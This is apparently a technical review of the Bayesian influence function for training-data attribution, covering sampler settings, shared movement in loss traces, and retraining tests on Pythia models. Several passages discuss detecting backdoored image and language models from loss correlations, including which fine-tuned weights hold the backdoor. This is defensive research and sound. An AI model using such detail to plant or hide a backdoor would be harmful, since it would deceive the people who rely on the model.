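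In a long run, RMSprop preconditioning should leave the threshold roughly unchanged. But before a chain has settled, its variance in a flat direction after t steps is about εt instead of 1/γ, so stopping early has the same effect as stronger localisation. In the Pythia speed benchmark, the variance under plain SGLD averaged 30% of its final value, which corresponds to a γ of 1,000 and a threshold of 33 instead of 10. RMSprop gives every weight its own step size, so in an unsettled chain every weight also has its own threshold.

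### The sweep on Pythia-14M

On CIFAR-10, the LDS hardly depended on the settings as long as the loss had levelled off. But when Kreer and colleagues searched widely over the sampler settings on Pythia-14M, the LDS varied considerably. The settings in the table are the best they found.

Even there, the BIF scored lower than GradSim. Excessive localisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a BIF that had turned into GradSim should have scored about as well as GradSim. Other possible causes include too few independent draws, movement that all the losses share, and sampling only some of the weights. Kreer and colleagues blame "the current immaturity of SGLD sampling practice" and say the interplay of nβ, γ and the step size is not yet well understood in language models. They expect better settings to close the gap but have not yet shown that any do.

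### Temperature as resolution

Kreer and colleagues suggest that the temperature sets the resolution at which the sampler explores the loss. If a change to the weights raises the mean loss by much less than 1/(nβ), the new weights are almost as probable as the old ones. The value of 1/(nβ) is 0.1 at nβ = 10 and 0.0005 at nβ = 2,000. At nβ = 10, the sampler might therefore distinguish fruit from telephones but not lemons from oranges.

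Elliott and Murfet give a physics example in which temperature clearly has such an effect. They simulate a 20 × 20 grid of magnetic spins, each of which points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. A wall with a single gap divides the grid into two halves. They measure how strongly one spin in the left half covaries with the total of each half. At high temperatures, both covariances are small. At an inverse temperature of about 0.35, the covariance with the left half is more than 25 times that with the right. Near 0.44, alignment spreads through the gap and the ratio falls towards 1. The same wall therefore shows up clearly in the covariances only within a certain range of temperatures.

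On Inception-v1, training on oranges helps the prediction for a lemon according to the BIF and harms it according to EK-FAC. The resolution idea could explain this disagreement, because the BIF used an nβ of only 10. But damping alone could also explain it. If the steep direction in the two-direction example above is "fruit or not" and the flat one is "which fruit", the classical formula alone gives a helpful influence with strong damping and a harmful one with weak damping. We could test this by running EK-FAC again with a damping constant of 100, to match the BIF's threshold. If the oranges then became helpful, damping would be enough to explain the disagreement.

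Raising nβ and γ together could test the effect of temperature alone, because it keeps the damping constant fixed. If the resolution idea is right, correlations between related classes should turn negative as nβ rises, first between broad categories and last between closely related classes. The WordNet hierarchy would give the expected order in advance.

In the loss-kernel experiments of Adam and colleagues, weakening the localisation by lowering γ grouped images by colour instead of by category. This doesn't fit the resolution view well, because on that view a lower γ gives flat directions more weight and should have revealed finer categories. With weaker localisation, the sampler may have moved too far from the trained network.

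### Which weights the sampler moves

Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights in most of their language-model experiments. They also sampled the feed-forward weights in the speed benchmark and in some extra token illustrations for Pythia-2.8B. Attention holds about 30% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B but only about 3% in Pythia-14M, where most of the weights belong to the vocabulary tables. The retraining test on Pythia-14M fine-tuned all the weights, but the BIF scores left out any influence that acted through the roughly 97% outside attention.

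Fixing some weights also changes how far the others can move. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (u + v)², which doesn't change if u rises and v falls by the same amount. With nβ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the variance of u is 5.1 when both weights can move but only 0.48 when v is fixed, because changes in v can no longer offset changes in u. If two examples' losses depend on u alone, their covariance shrinks by the same factor of about ten. In a real network, this factor differs between directions, so restricting the weights can change the ranking as well as the scale. EK-FAC similarly simplifies by treating layers as independent, but it still sums the contributions of all the layers it covers.

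Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't say in their paper whether they sampled the original weights of their language models, the LoRA adapters or both, though they have published their code. LoRA, which they used to fine-tune Gemma, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of the size they used has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The choice affects how we should interpret their near-perfect detection scores. Fine-tuning had stored the backdoor in the adapters, so if they sampled only those, they perturbed only the weights that held the backdoor. A defender who receives a finished model usually wouldn't know which weights to sample.

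Research on gradient methods gives some guidance about which layers to choose. Yeh and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors, give the best influence estimates. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this on four language models, including Llama-3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, and found that the middle attention layers worked better than the embeddings. They added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned each model and computed influence separately for the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the final classifier. For each group, they removed the 30% of examples with the most harmful scores, retrained the model and compared its accuracy, repeating each test with ten random seeds.

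This gives some support for sampling attention weights, at least for finding bad training examples. But Vitel and Chhabra did not test feed-forward blocks as a separate group, and they note that methods for editing a model's knowledge often locate facts in those blocks. A sampler that moves only attention weights could therefore miss the texts that taught the model a fact. They also found that averaging over layers can hide useful information, because contributions from different layers cancel. Ranking the examples within each layer and then combining the ranks often worked better. The BIF has no direct equivalent of this when the sampler moves all the layers at once, but one could combine rankings from different groups of layers, which would require a separate run for each group.

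### Choosing settings without retraining

A steady loss and scores that repeat between chains are the obvious criteria for choosing settings when a model takes too much compute to retrain, but used alone they could lead to settings at which the sampler reliably reproduces GradSim. Both criteria favour strong localisation, because chains settle faster when γ is larger.

GradSim can also be used to check a BIF run, because at a very large γ the normalised BIF should match minus the cosine between gradients computed on the same weights. If it doesn't, the run has too few draws or the program has an error. Lowering γ step by step then shows where the two rankings start to differ, and so where curvature begins to matter.

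The rise in the loss provides a second check at no extra cost. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues give the formula

nβ × (rise in mean loss) = ½ Σ nβh/(nβh + γ)

where the sum runs over all directions. A direction far above the threshold adds ½ and one far below it adds almost nothing. If the mean loss rises by 0.5 at nβ = 200, the left side is 100, so the loss has taken control of roughly 200 directions. A result close to zero means that the localising pull controls nearly all of them. The rise itself also shows whether the sampled networks still perform about as well as the trained one.

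These checks can rule out bad settings but can't show that the scores are useful. Vitel and Chhabra propose measuring how well the scores find noise added deliberately to the data. In their tests, this detection rate was a good predictor of accuracy after filtering and retraining. The same approach could work for the BIF during fine-tuning, although settings that are good for finding corrupted examples may not be the best for explaining ordinary behaviour.

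Another option is to choose the settings on a model small enough to retrain. *Patterning in Practice* provides some support for this. It calculated new weights for the training examples of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and the same weights also reduced bias in models of 2 and 27 billion parameters. This shows that scores can transfer between sizes, but not that settings can. Curvature changes from model to model, so copying nβ and γ could put the threshold in a quite different part of the spectrum.

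When retraining is possible, researchers may tune the settings on the same results they use to test the method. The main figure in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses the settings whose scores agreed best with leave-one-out retraining. The agreement varied smoothly with the settings, so the best result was probably not a fluke. But it shows how well the BIF can do when retraining has already identified the best settings, and a user without that information can't expect to do as well.

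The bias from picking the best result can be large relative to the score when true scores are low. If 40 settings are equally good and each measured LDS has an independent error of 0.02, the best will typically look about 0.04 better than it is. That is substantial next to the BIF's best score of 0.11 on Pythia-14M, where the BIF lost to EK-FAC even with the bias in its favour. Choosing the settings on half of the retrained models and half of the queries, and reporting the LDS on the other halves, avoids the bias without extra retraining.

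## Why do all the losses move together, and what does that do to the scores?

Random changes to trained weights usually make a network worse, and a worse network tends to have higher losses on most examples at once. Two examples with nothing in common can therefore have loss traces that rise and fall together. To separate this effect from a specific relationship, write the loss of example i at draw t as

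ℓᵢ(t) = mᵢ + aᵢ·c(t) + rᵢ(t)

Here mᵢ is the example's mean loss over the draws, c(t) is the movement that all examples share, aᵢ is how strongly example i takes part in it, and rᵢ(t) is the remainder. The shared movement c(t) is the common mode. The term comes from signal measurement, where it means a disturbance that affects both wires of a pair equally, so that subtracting one voltage from the other removes it. Kreer and colleagues don't use the term, but their scores include the effect. If the remainders are uncorrelated with c, then

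Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = aᵢaⱼ·Var(c) + Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Only the second term shows whether the two examples have anything specific in common.

### How a shared movement hides a relationship

Suppose every aᵢ is 1, the common mode has variance 9, and each remainder has variance 1. Each loss then has variance 10. If the remainders of a query and a training example correlate at 0.5, the two losses have covariance 9.5 and correlation 0.95. For an unrelated training example, the covariance is 9.0 and the correlation is 0.90. Either score on its own would look like evidence of a very close relationship.

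With 50 independent draws, the standard errors of the two correlations are about 0.014 and 0.027. Both pairs contain the same query, so their errors partly cancel, and the gap of 0.05 is 2.2 standard errors rather than the 1.6 it would be if the errors were independent. The table compares four possible scores on that basis.

| Score | Related example | Unrelated example | Gap in standard errors |
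|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Covariance of remainders | 0.5 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Correlation of remainders | 0.5 | 0 | 2.8 |

The raw covariance does worst. The common mode cancels when we compare two training examples, but it remains in the query's trace and adds a lot of noise to the comparison. Ranking the two examples by covariance takes nine times as many draws as it would if the query had no common mode.

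More draws reduce this noise, but they can't correct for differences in aᵢ. An unrelated example with an aᵢ of 2 has a covariance of 18 with the query, nearly twice that of the related example. Using the correlation instead lowers its score to 0.94, still above the 0.90 of the other unrelated example. An unrelated example that moved only with the common mode would score 0.949, almost the same as the related one.

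Correlation is therefore only a partial remedy. It stops examples with volatile losses from dominating, which is why Lyons Keenan and colleagues use it by default in their backdoor detector. They found that anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses. But the size of the changes in loss can also be informative. With the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises differences in mean and variance, their class-wise detector had an average defence rating of 0.93 across 25 combinations of datasets and attacks, compared with 0.91 for ordinary correlation. The rating runs from 0 to 1 and rewards blocking attacks without rejecting clean images.

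### Random damage to the weights

One source of the common mode is the curvature of the losses. To second order, the covariance of two losses is the first-order term ∇ℓᵢᵀΣ∇ℓⱼ plus ½ tr(HᵢΣHⱼΣ), where Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the Hessians of the two losses and Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights. The first-order term can have either sign. The second-order term can't be negative if both Hessians are positive semidefinite, meaning that neither loss curves downwards in any direction. To see this, let P = Σ^½HᵢΣ^½ and Q = Σ^½HⱼΣ^½. Both are positive semidefinite, so they have square roots, and

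tr(HᵢΣHⱼΣ) = tr(PQ) = ‖P^½Q^½‖² ≥ 0

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In other words, if both losses rise whichever way the weights move, they both tend to be high when the weights are far from their trained values. Individual losses in a real network can curve downwards in some directions, so the result isn't guaranteed there, but it always holds for the Gauss–Newton approximation.

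In the two-example network from the first section, for example, the losses are ℓ₁ = (w² + 1) − 2w and ℓ₂ = (w² + 1) + 2w. Both contain w², which grows as the weight moves away from zero in either direction. This common mode has a variance of 0.08. The remainders, −2w and +2w, have a covariance of −0.80. Adding the two gives the covariance of −0.72 we found before.

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the training examples add up to zero, so a query's first-order covariances with them also add up to zero. The first-order terms therefore can't make all the losses move together. If a query has a positive covariance with nearly every training example, the cause must be curvature, a problem with the sampling, or trained weights that are not at a minimum.

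The second-order term can also grow with the number of parameters. Suppose the two Hessians and Σ have the same axes. If the losses have curvatures hᵢ and hⱼ in one of these directions, and the weights have variance s² in it, then that direction contributes ½hᵢhⱼs⁴. These contributions are never negative, so doubling the number of equally curved directions doubles the term. The first-order contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel.

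However, a large rise in the loss can come with a weak common mode. If the mean loss rises by R, with equal contributions from k directions, its standard deviation is R√(2/k). A rise of 0.5 from 200 directions gives a standard deviation of 0.05, but the same rise from two million directions gives only 0.0005, because the fluctuations average out. Random damage therefore produces a strong common mode only when a fairly small number of steep directions accounts for much of the rise.

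### Drift from the starting point

If a run records the burn-in period, every loss trace starts low and ends higher, and this shared trend adds to every covariance. It does so even for two examples that depend on entirely separate weights, whose losses would be uncorrelated if they varied only because of random perturbations to the weights.

The rate at which plain SGLD settles in flat directions lets us estimate how much of the rise in the loss remained when each run started recording. The last column gives the standard deviation that this remaining drift adds to a trace, as a percentage of the total rise.

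| Run | Burn-in steps | Draws per chain | Rise still to come | Standard deviation of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 retraining test | 0 | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| Inception-v1 comparison | 10 | 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| Pythia-14M retraining test | 150 | 300 | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-2.8B token illustrations | 100 | 1,000 | 57% | 14% |
| Pythia speed benchmark | 0 | 500 | 100% | 15% |
| ResNet-18 backdoor test | 250 | 1,750 | 8% | 1% |
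| Gemma 2-2B backdoor test | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

These figures are rough because they ignore curvature and the preconditioning that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used in their runs. For comparison, once the mean loss has settled, its standard deviation is 10% of its rise if that rise comes from 200 equally steep directions. Drift could therefore be the largest part of the common mode on CIFAR-10. If the total rise were 0.5, the drift would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and two unrelated images whose losses also varied independently with the same standard deviation would correlate at 0.5.

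Longer runs dilute the drift slowly. Once a run is much longer than the settling time, the drift's standard deviation falls only with the square root of the number of draws. A burn-in works much better. With the Gemma settings, discarding the first 60 draws would remove 95% of the drift.

The CIFAR-10 run matched EK-FAC in predicting the effect of retraining despite having no burn-in, possibly because of how the test is designed. When all the training subsets have the same size, adding a constant to all of a query's scores shifts every predicted loss by the same amount, so the subsets' ranking doesn't change. The definition in Kreer and colleagues' paper includes each image independently at random, so the sizes vary a little. The common mode then predicts lower losses for larger subsets, which is usually correct. A good LDS is therefore not evidence that the common mode is small.

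### Differences between chains

Chains can also settle at different loss levels. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of the pooled draws, for chains of equal length, into two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within chains + covariance of the chain means

Kreer and colleagues subtract a single mean, taken over the draws from all the chains, so their estimate includes both the covariance within chains and the covariance between chain means. *Structural Inference* computes a covariance within each chain and averages the results, which leaves out the covariance between chain means.

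Suppose two unrelated losses are sampled in four chains. Each loss has a variance of 0.01 within every chain, and both have means of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 in the four chains. The chain means have a variance of 0.0125, so pooling the draws gives the two losses a correlation of 0.56, although they are uncorrelated within each chain. In the Pythia-14M test, Kreer and colleagues stacked the chains and treated them as one. They justify this by noting that duplicate samples are unlikely, but chains without duplicates can still have different means.

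Centring each chain on its own mean removes this effect, but it can also remove real influence. If a chain is short compared with its relaxation time, much of its movement along flat directions appears only as a difference between chains, which centring removes. With the settings of the Pythia-2.8B illustrations, nearly half the variance of a loss that depends on a flat direction would lie between the chains under plain SGLD. Keeping the differences between chains is also unreliable, because five chains provide only five means, and the correlation between two unrelated sets of five numbers has a standard error of 0.5. A reliable estimate for these directions would need longer chains or many more of them.

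Centring within chains also doesn't remove the upward drift, because the drift occurs inside every chain. One could instead subtract from each loss its average across chains at the same step. The drift is about the same in every chain, so this removes most of it while keeping the slow differences between chains. With C chains, the subtraction multiplies all covariances by 1 − 1/C, which doesn't affect the ranking.

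### What the image models show

Inception-v1 seems to have a much weaker common mode than the worked example. Kreer and colleagues found that the lowest scores were often about a tenth the size of the highest, which means correlations of about 0.1 or less. With a common mode as strong as the worked example's, unrelated photographs would correlate at about 0.9. The modular-arithmetic experiment of Adam and colleagues also suggests a weak common mode, since losses from the two tasks had covariances close to zero.

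Kreer and colleagues were surprised to find few strongly negative correlations, since EK-FAC's highest and lowest scores are often similar in size. A common mode would push correlations upwards and could hide some of the negative ones. But a lack of strongly negative scores isn't suspicious in itself. Even if a query's first-order covariances add up to zero, about 1,300 images of the same class can have strongly positive ones as long as more than a million others are very slightly negative.

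For two of the four query images shown, the BIF and EK-FAC disagree about the sign for some of the training images. For the lemon, for example, only the BIF rates the oranges as helpful. A common mode would shift scores in this direction, since it makes every example look more helpful. However, it would raise the scores of telephones just as much, and oranges are among the highest-ranked images for the lemon. The explanation must therefore involve something that fruit images share and other images don't.

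Kreer and colleagues suggest that networks learn broad categories before fine distinctions, so early in training any picture of a fruit may raise the network's scores for all fruit classes. Curvature could have a similar effect. The term ½ tr(HᵢΣHⱼΣ) is largest for pairs of losses that are sensitive to the same weights, so random damage to the features that detect fruit would raise the losses on lemons and oranges together. To test whether the shared movement is specific to fruit or common to all images, one could subtract from every trace first the mean loss over all images and then the mean loss over fruit images. If the oranges are scored as harmful only after the second subtraction, the movement is specific to fruit.

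Lyons Keenan and colleagues correct for a narrower kind of shared movement, which noise in a classifier's last layer causes among images of the same class. When they cluster test images by the correlations of their losses, they set the distance between any two images with the same predicted class to infinity. This version of the detector reached an average rating of 0.97, but we can't attribute the improvement to the correction, because the clustering also uses similarities among the backdoored images. Their class-wise detector instead relies on the high correlations within a class.

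### What susceptibilities show in a language model

*Structural Inference* provides related evidence from a 3-million-weight language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. For each head, the sampler moves only that head's weights. The head's susceptibility to a token is minus the covariance between the mean loss over the data and the amount by which the token's loss exceeds that mean. A negative value means the token's loss rises more than the average when damage to the head raises the mean loss.

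The study took 20,000 tokens from each dataset, standardised the values for each head, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. One pattern accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, and it was nearly the same for every head. Tokens that start words and tokens for spaces had negative values, while word endings and closing brackets had positive ones.

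Each susceptibility measures how a token's loss covaries with the mean loss, which is roughly the common mode when the remainders average out. The result therefore implies that the strengths aᵢ differ systematically between kinds of token, in much the same way whichever head the sampler moves. In a token-level BIF, we would expect word starts to have larger covariances with almost every other token than word endings do. The percentages describe a pattern across heads, so they don't measure how much of the variance in the loss traces is shared. Kreer and colleagues don't report that share for the Pythia models.

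The second component contained the more specific structure, though it accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39% of the variance. In all four training runs, it separated the heads that continue repeated sequences of tokens (the induction circuit) from the other heads. Removing the dominant pattern would make this structure much easier to see, but that pattern is also meaningful because it reflects how the model divides text into words.

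Studies of susceptibilities have made different choices here. *Structural Inference* subtracts each head's mean over the tokens. According to Elliott and Murfet, *Towards Spectroscopy* does the same, divides by the head's standard deviation, and then subtracts each token's mean over all the components of the model. This last step removes any pattern that is uniform across components, so it would remove most of the first component if applied to the smaller model. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the unknown scale factor that sampling one component at a time leaves in that component's susceptibilities.

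The common mode is useful in backdoor detection. For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues score a prompt by its average correlation with the trusted examples. If all traces are scaled to the same variance, this average equals the covariance between the prompt's trace and the mean trace of the trusted examples. The score therefore measures how strongly a prompt's loss follows the movement that ordinary prompts share. The detector's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every language-model test, which suggests that ordinary prompts do share a movement and that backdoored prompts follow it less. Subtracting the trusted examples' mean trace from their traces would remove the signal that the detector uses.

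### Subtracting the mean loss

Let L̄ = (1/n)Σⱼℓⱼ be the mean training loss at each draw. Subtracting it from the loss of training example i changes the influence on an observable φ to

−Cov(φ, ℓᵢ − L̄) = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ) + Cov(φ, L̄)

The added term is the same for every training example, so it changes what the score means but not how the examples rank by covariance for a given query. By linearity, the new score is the response of φ to adding one unit of weight to example i and removing 1/n of a unit from every example, including i, so that the total stays the same. Elliott and Murfet obtain the subtraction by allowing only changes that keep the total weight constant.

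When φ is a query loss, a positive score now means that the training example helps the query less than the average training example does, though it may still help. In the worked example, if the average covariance with the query is 9.0, the related example's score changes from −9.5 to −0.5 and the unrelated example's from −9.0 to zero.

Whether we add weight to an example or move weight to it from the others affects comparisons with EK-FAC. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient of L̄ is zero, so the classical influence is the same either way. The BIF differs because of the curvature terms. In the two-example network, subtracting the mean changes the BIF from 0.72 to 0.80, which is exactly the damped classical influence. A fair comparison of signs between the BIF and EK-FAC should therefore use the BIF with the mean subtracted. The mean should cover a representative sample of the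 training data, because the gradients of a small, unusual set of examples need not cancel.

When the scores are correlations, subtracting the mean from the training losses can change the ranking, because it also changes each trace's standard deviation. The new ranking is often better, because an unrelated example can score highly when its loss follows the common mode and little else, and subtracting the mean removes most of that example's correlation with the query.

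Subtracting the mean from the query loss is different, because it can change the ranking by covariance as well. The score becomes

−Cov(ℓ_q − L̄, ℓᵢ) = −Cov(ℓ_q, ℓᵢ) + Cov(L̄, ℓᵢ)

and the added term now depends on the training example. Suppose that example A has a covariance of 3 with the query and 3 with the mean loss, while example B has covariances of 2 and 0.5. By the original BIF, A has the stronger influence. After the subtraction, A scores zero and B scores −1.5, because A helps the query no more than it helps everything else. The new ranking shows which examples matter for this query in particular. It can also be much less noisy, as in the worked example, where removing the common mode from the query reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of nine. In their influence matrix, Elliott and Murfet subtract the mean loss on both sides.

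Subtracting the same L̄ from every trace removes the common mode completely only if all the examples have the same aᵢ, which is doubtful given the results for tokens. To allow for different values of aᵢ, one can regress each example's trace on L̄, with a constant term, and correlate the residuals. This gives the partial correlation. In the worked example, it recovers 0.5 for the related pair and zero for the unrelated pair, and it would still give zero if the unrelated example had an aᵢ of 2.

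### Removing the first principal component

One can also apply principal component analysis to the loss traces and subtract the first component from each. This allows for different values of aᵢ without specifying the common mode in advance. When the common mode dominates, as in the worked example, the first component is almost identical to it.

Removing the first component is risky because it is the strongest pattern in the traces, whatever its cause. In the two-example network, the strongest pattern is the losses moving in opposite directions, which has a variance of 1.60, compared with 0.16 for their shared movement. Removing it leaves only the w² that both losses contain, so their correlation changes from −0.82 to +1. Subtracting the mean would instead leave −2w and +2w, with a correlation of −1. In a set of texts in two languages, the first component might well be the contrast between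 the languages.

Before removing the component, one can therefore check its sign and size for each example. A common mode should have the same sign for nearly all examples and closely follow the mean loss. If half the values are positive and half are negative, the component is a contrast between groups and probably contains real influence.

### When the shared part is real influence

Whether to remove the common mode depends on its source. Drift during burn-in is never influence, because the covariance formula applies to a fixed distribution that a drifting chain hasn't reached. But the effect of curvature is a property of the localised posterior, which narrows when almost any example gets extra weight. Subtracting the mean removes part of the higher-order information that Kreer and colleagues count among the advantages of the BIF.

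This effect may not matter for real training, which produces one set of weights instead of a cloud of random perturbations around it. If retraining has no equivalent of the narrowing cloud, the curvature term predicts a benefit that retraining doesn't produce.

Shared influence can also be real in ordinary training. When a model has not finished learning, almost any text may teach it something about spelling or grammar and so lower its loss on all other text. The same can happen when a model starts to adapt to a new kind of text. In the Pythia-14M test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a partly trained model for a single pass over Wikipedia articles, so each article may have improved its predictions for all the others. The shared part matters when deciding whether to collect more such articles, but any part that is the same for every article doesn't affect which ones to include in a training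 set of fixed size.

The common mode might also help to explain why the BIF scored only 0.11 on that test, though drift is an unlikely cause because the burn-in was long. Kreer and colleagues computed the scores from correlations between whole sequences and from averaged covariances between tokens, and both gave the same LDS, so normalisation alone didn't help. Noise from the common mode in the query losses is still a possible cause, and so are differences in aᵢ. With the stored traces and the retrained models' losses, one could check this without new sampling by subtracting the mean query loss from the traces and recomputing the LDS. One would also have to subtract each retrained model's mean query loss from its actual losses, because the centred scores no longer predict changes that affect all queries equally. This would also remove the part of the retraining randomness that raises or lowers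 every query's loss together.

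## Do the estimates predict anything in language models?

The most direct evidence comes from a retraining test on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. BIF scores predicted the outcomes about half as well as EK-FAC scores did. Other results are more favourable to the BIF, but they come from easier tasks or involve no retraining. Classical influence functions also have trouble in language models, so sampling may not explain all of the shortfall.

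### The retraining test on Pythia-14M

Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia-14M checkpoint from step 45,000 of training on Wikipedia articles from the Pile. The articles made up 4,096 training sequences and 256 query sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. The researchers drew 100 random halves of the training sequences, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each half, and compared the losses on the query sequences with the predictions of three methods.

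| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF, best settings | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 256 queries all depend on the same 100 fine-tuned models, so a chance match between predictions and outcomes can raise the LDS of many queries at once. Kreer and colleagues don't say what the standard deviations describe. Assuming they describe the spread over the queries, the standard error of the BIF's average LDS would be 0.007 if the queries were independent, which would put the average far above zero. If the queries were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be 0.11, as large as the average itself. Shuffling the 100 outcomes among the subsets many times would show how high an average LDS can get by chance.

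### Errors that all three methods share

Even the best method did poorly here, perhaps partly because the test involved so little training. Half of the training set is about 2,048 sequences, or eight gradient steps at the listed batch size of 256. Over so few steps, an extra sequence mostly moves the weights along its own gradient. The query's loss then changes by roughly the inner product of the query's gradient and the sequence's gradient, which is what GradSim calculates. The inverse Hessian describes where the weights would settle after much longer training, so it adds little here. This would explain why EK-FAC barely beat GradSim.

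The optimiser is another likely source of error. The test used AdamW, which, like RMSprop, rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. None of the three methods accounts for this.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters for methods that follow training step by step. For their ground truth, they left one example out of a single update, replayed the rest of the training unchanged and recorded the change in a validation loss. They compared two versions of an attribution method, one that assumes plain gradient descent and one that follows AdamW's actual updates.

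| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The last two columns give the rank correlation with the ground truth. Following the right optimiser nearly doubled this correlation in every row. The correlation fell as the learning rate rose, because the method treats the effect of each update as linear, which is less accurate for larger steps. No sampler was involved, so these errors come from the attribution formula. A perfect sampler would not remove them from the BIF, whose distribution of weights contains no information about the optimiser.

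The shared errors can explain why all the scores on Pythia-14M were low, but they don't easily explain why the BIF's score was half GradSim's. For example, randomness in the fine-tuning weakens every method's correlation with the outcomes by the same factor.

### Errors specific to the BIF

Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect better samplers and settings to close it. If they are right, the scores from the Pythia-14M run must contain a lot of random error, a systematic bias from the sampler, or both.

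Comparing two independent sampling runs with the same settings would show how much random error lowers the BIF's score, without any more fine-tuning. Random error multiplies the correlation with the outcomes by √R, where R is the correlation between the two runs' predictions. Suppose that a BIF without random error would have matched EK-FAC's 0.22. The measured score is half of that, so √R would have to be 0.5 and R only 0.25. If R were instead 0.8, random error would have lowered the score by only about a tenth, and most of the gap with EK-FAC would have another cause. Large random errors are plausible, since the run's 1,200 draws may be equivalent to only about 60 independent ones in flat directions.

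The choice of weights could also explain the gap, since the sampler varied only the attention weights, about 3% of the total. Computing GradSim from the attention weights alone would test this. If its LDS also fell to about 0.11, the restriction would be enough to explain the gap, and better sampling of the same weights wouldn't help much. If it stayed near 0.2, the sampler would be the most likely cause.

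### Related tokens in Pythia-2.8B

Kreer and colleagues' single-token examples look much better than the LDS. The loss on "She" correlates with the loss on its translation "elle", and the loss on "objectives" correlates with the losses on "goals", "motives" and the first part of "Maximizing". Other examples pair countries with countries and years with years. Chance would rarely produce such pairs, so the loss traces contain information about how the model treats these tokens.

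Finding these pairs may not require an influence method. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final internal state with an output vector for that token. If "3" and "three" have similar output vectors, a disturbance to the internal state changes their scores similarly. Comparing output vectors, which takes no sampling, might therefore find many of the same pairs. Kreer and colleagues report no such baseline, and they don't count how often the top match is sensible.

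The results were worse for whole passages. Kreer and colleagues used an AI assistant's answer to a question about its objective function as the query and ranked 400 training texts by their influence on the full answer. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC ranked obviously relevant texts at the top. The BIF's top texts shared common tokens with the answer, such as full stops, "for" and "to". Kreer and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small, that 400 texts may be too few to include a relevant one, and that adding up the scores over a full answer may hide the informative scores.

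Summing over token pairs can hide the relationships that make the token examples convincing, although the sum is still the right quantity for predicting the loss on the whole passage. If two passages each contain ten full stops, these form 100 pairs, while a rare word and its synonym form only one. In the Pythia-14M test, each score combined about a million token pairs. Single tokens can therefore match well even when the LDS for whole sequences is low.

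For this query, Kreer and colleagues found that BIF scores were more consistent across different settings than EK-FAC scores were across repeated runs with the same settings. EK-FAC estimates curvature from answers sampled from the model, so its scores can change from run to run. But consistent scores can still predict the results of retraining poorly.

### How influence changes during training

The BIF doesn't require a fully trained model, so one can also compute it at checkpoints along the way. The theory in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicts that influence will peak or change sign when a network moves from one way of solving a task to another. Suppose that the distribution of weights is split between an old solution U and a new one V, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The covariance of two losses is then the average covariance within the solutions plus

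p(1 − p) · (change in mean ℓᵢ from U to V) · (change in mean ℓⱼ from U to V)

If both losses fall by 1 in the transition, this term is 0.25 when the two solutions are equally likely, but only 0.09 when one has a probability of 0.9. Influence should therefore peak midway through the transition, and the peak should be largest for the examples whose losses change most.

The first test used a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. Early in training, while the network is learning to tell animals from plants, extra weight on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds, the same extra weight raises that loss. Retraining the network with one example left out at a time gave a similar pattern. Removing an example for only a short period of training had the largest effect when its BIF peaked during that period.

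The language-model experiments used successive checkpoints of Pythia. Tokens were sorted into classes, such as opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings and tokens that continue a repeated sequence, and the normalised BIF was averaged over all pairs of tokens from two classes. Influence among tokens that continue repeated sequences grew from around step 128 until about step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier research had found that the part of Pythia that copies repeated sequences develops on a similar schedule. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but this influence soon became harmful.

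These results are more reliable than scores for single pairs because they are averages. The average covariance between two classes of tokens is the covariance between their average loss traces, where the peculiarities of individual tokens largely cancel. But class averages can't show whether the BIF ranks the texts within a class correctly.

The peak at step 30,000 is also hard to interpret. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compute the BIF at successive checkpoints, but warn against comparing its absolute values across checkpoints because the localised posterior changes along with the model. With fixed settings, an increase in curvature alone could change the scores. The theoretical peak requires a distribution that covers both the old and the new solution, and a sampler that stays close to one checkpoint may never reach the other solution.

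An intervention on a small language model provides firmer evidence. Giving extra weight to repeated sequences sped up the development of the copying mechanism, and the effect was much larger when the weight was added as the mechanism began to form than when it was added earlier. The BIF had indicated this timing, but the loss on repeated sequences might have done so too, since it should start to fall when the mechanism forms.

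### Detecting unusual behaviour

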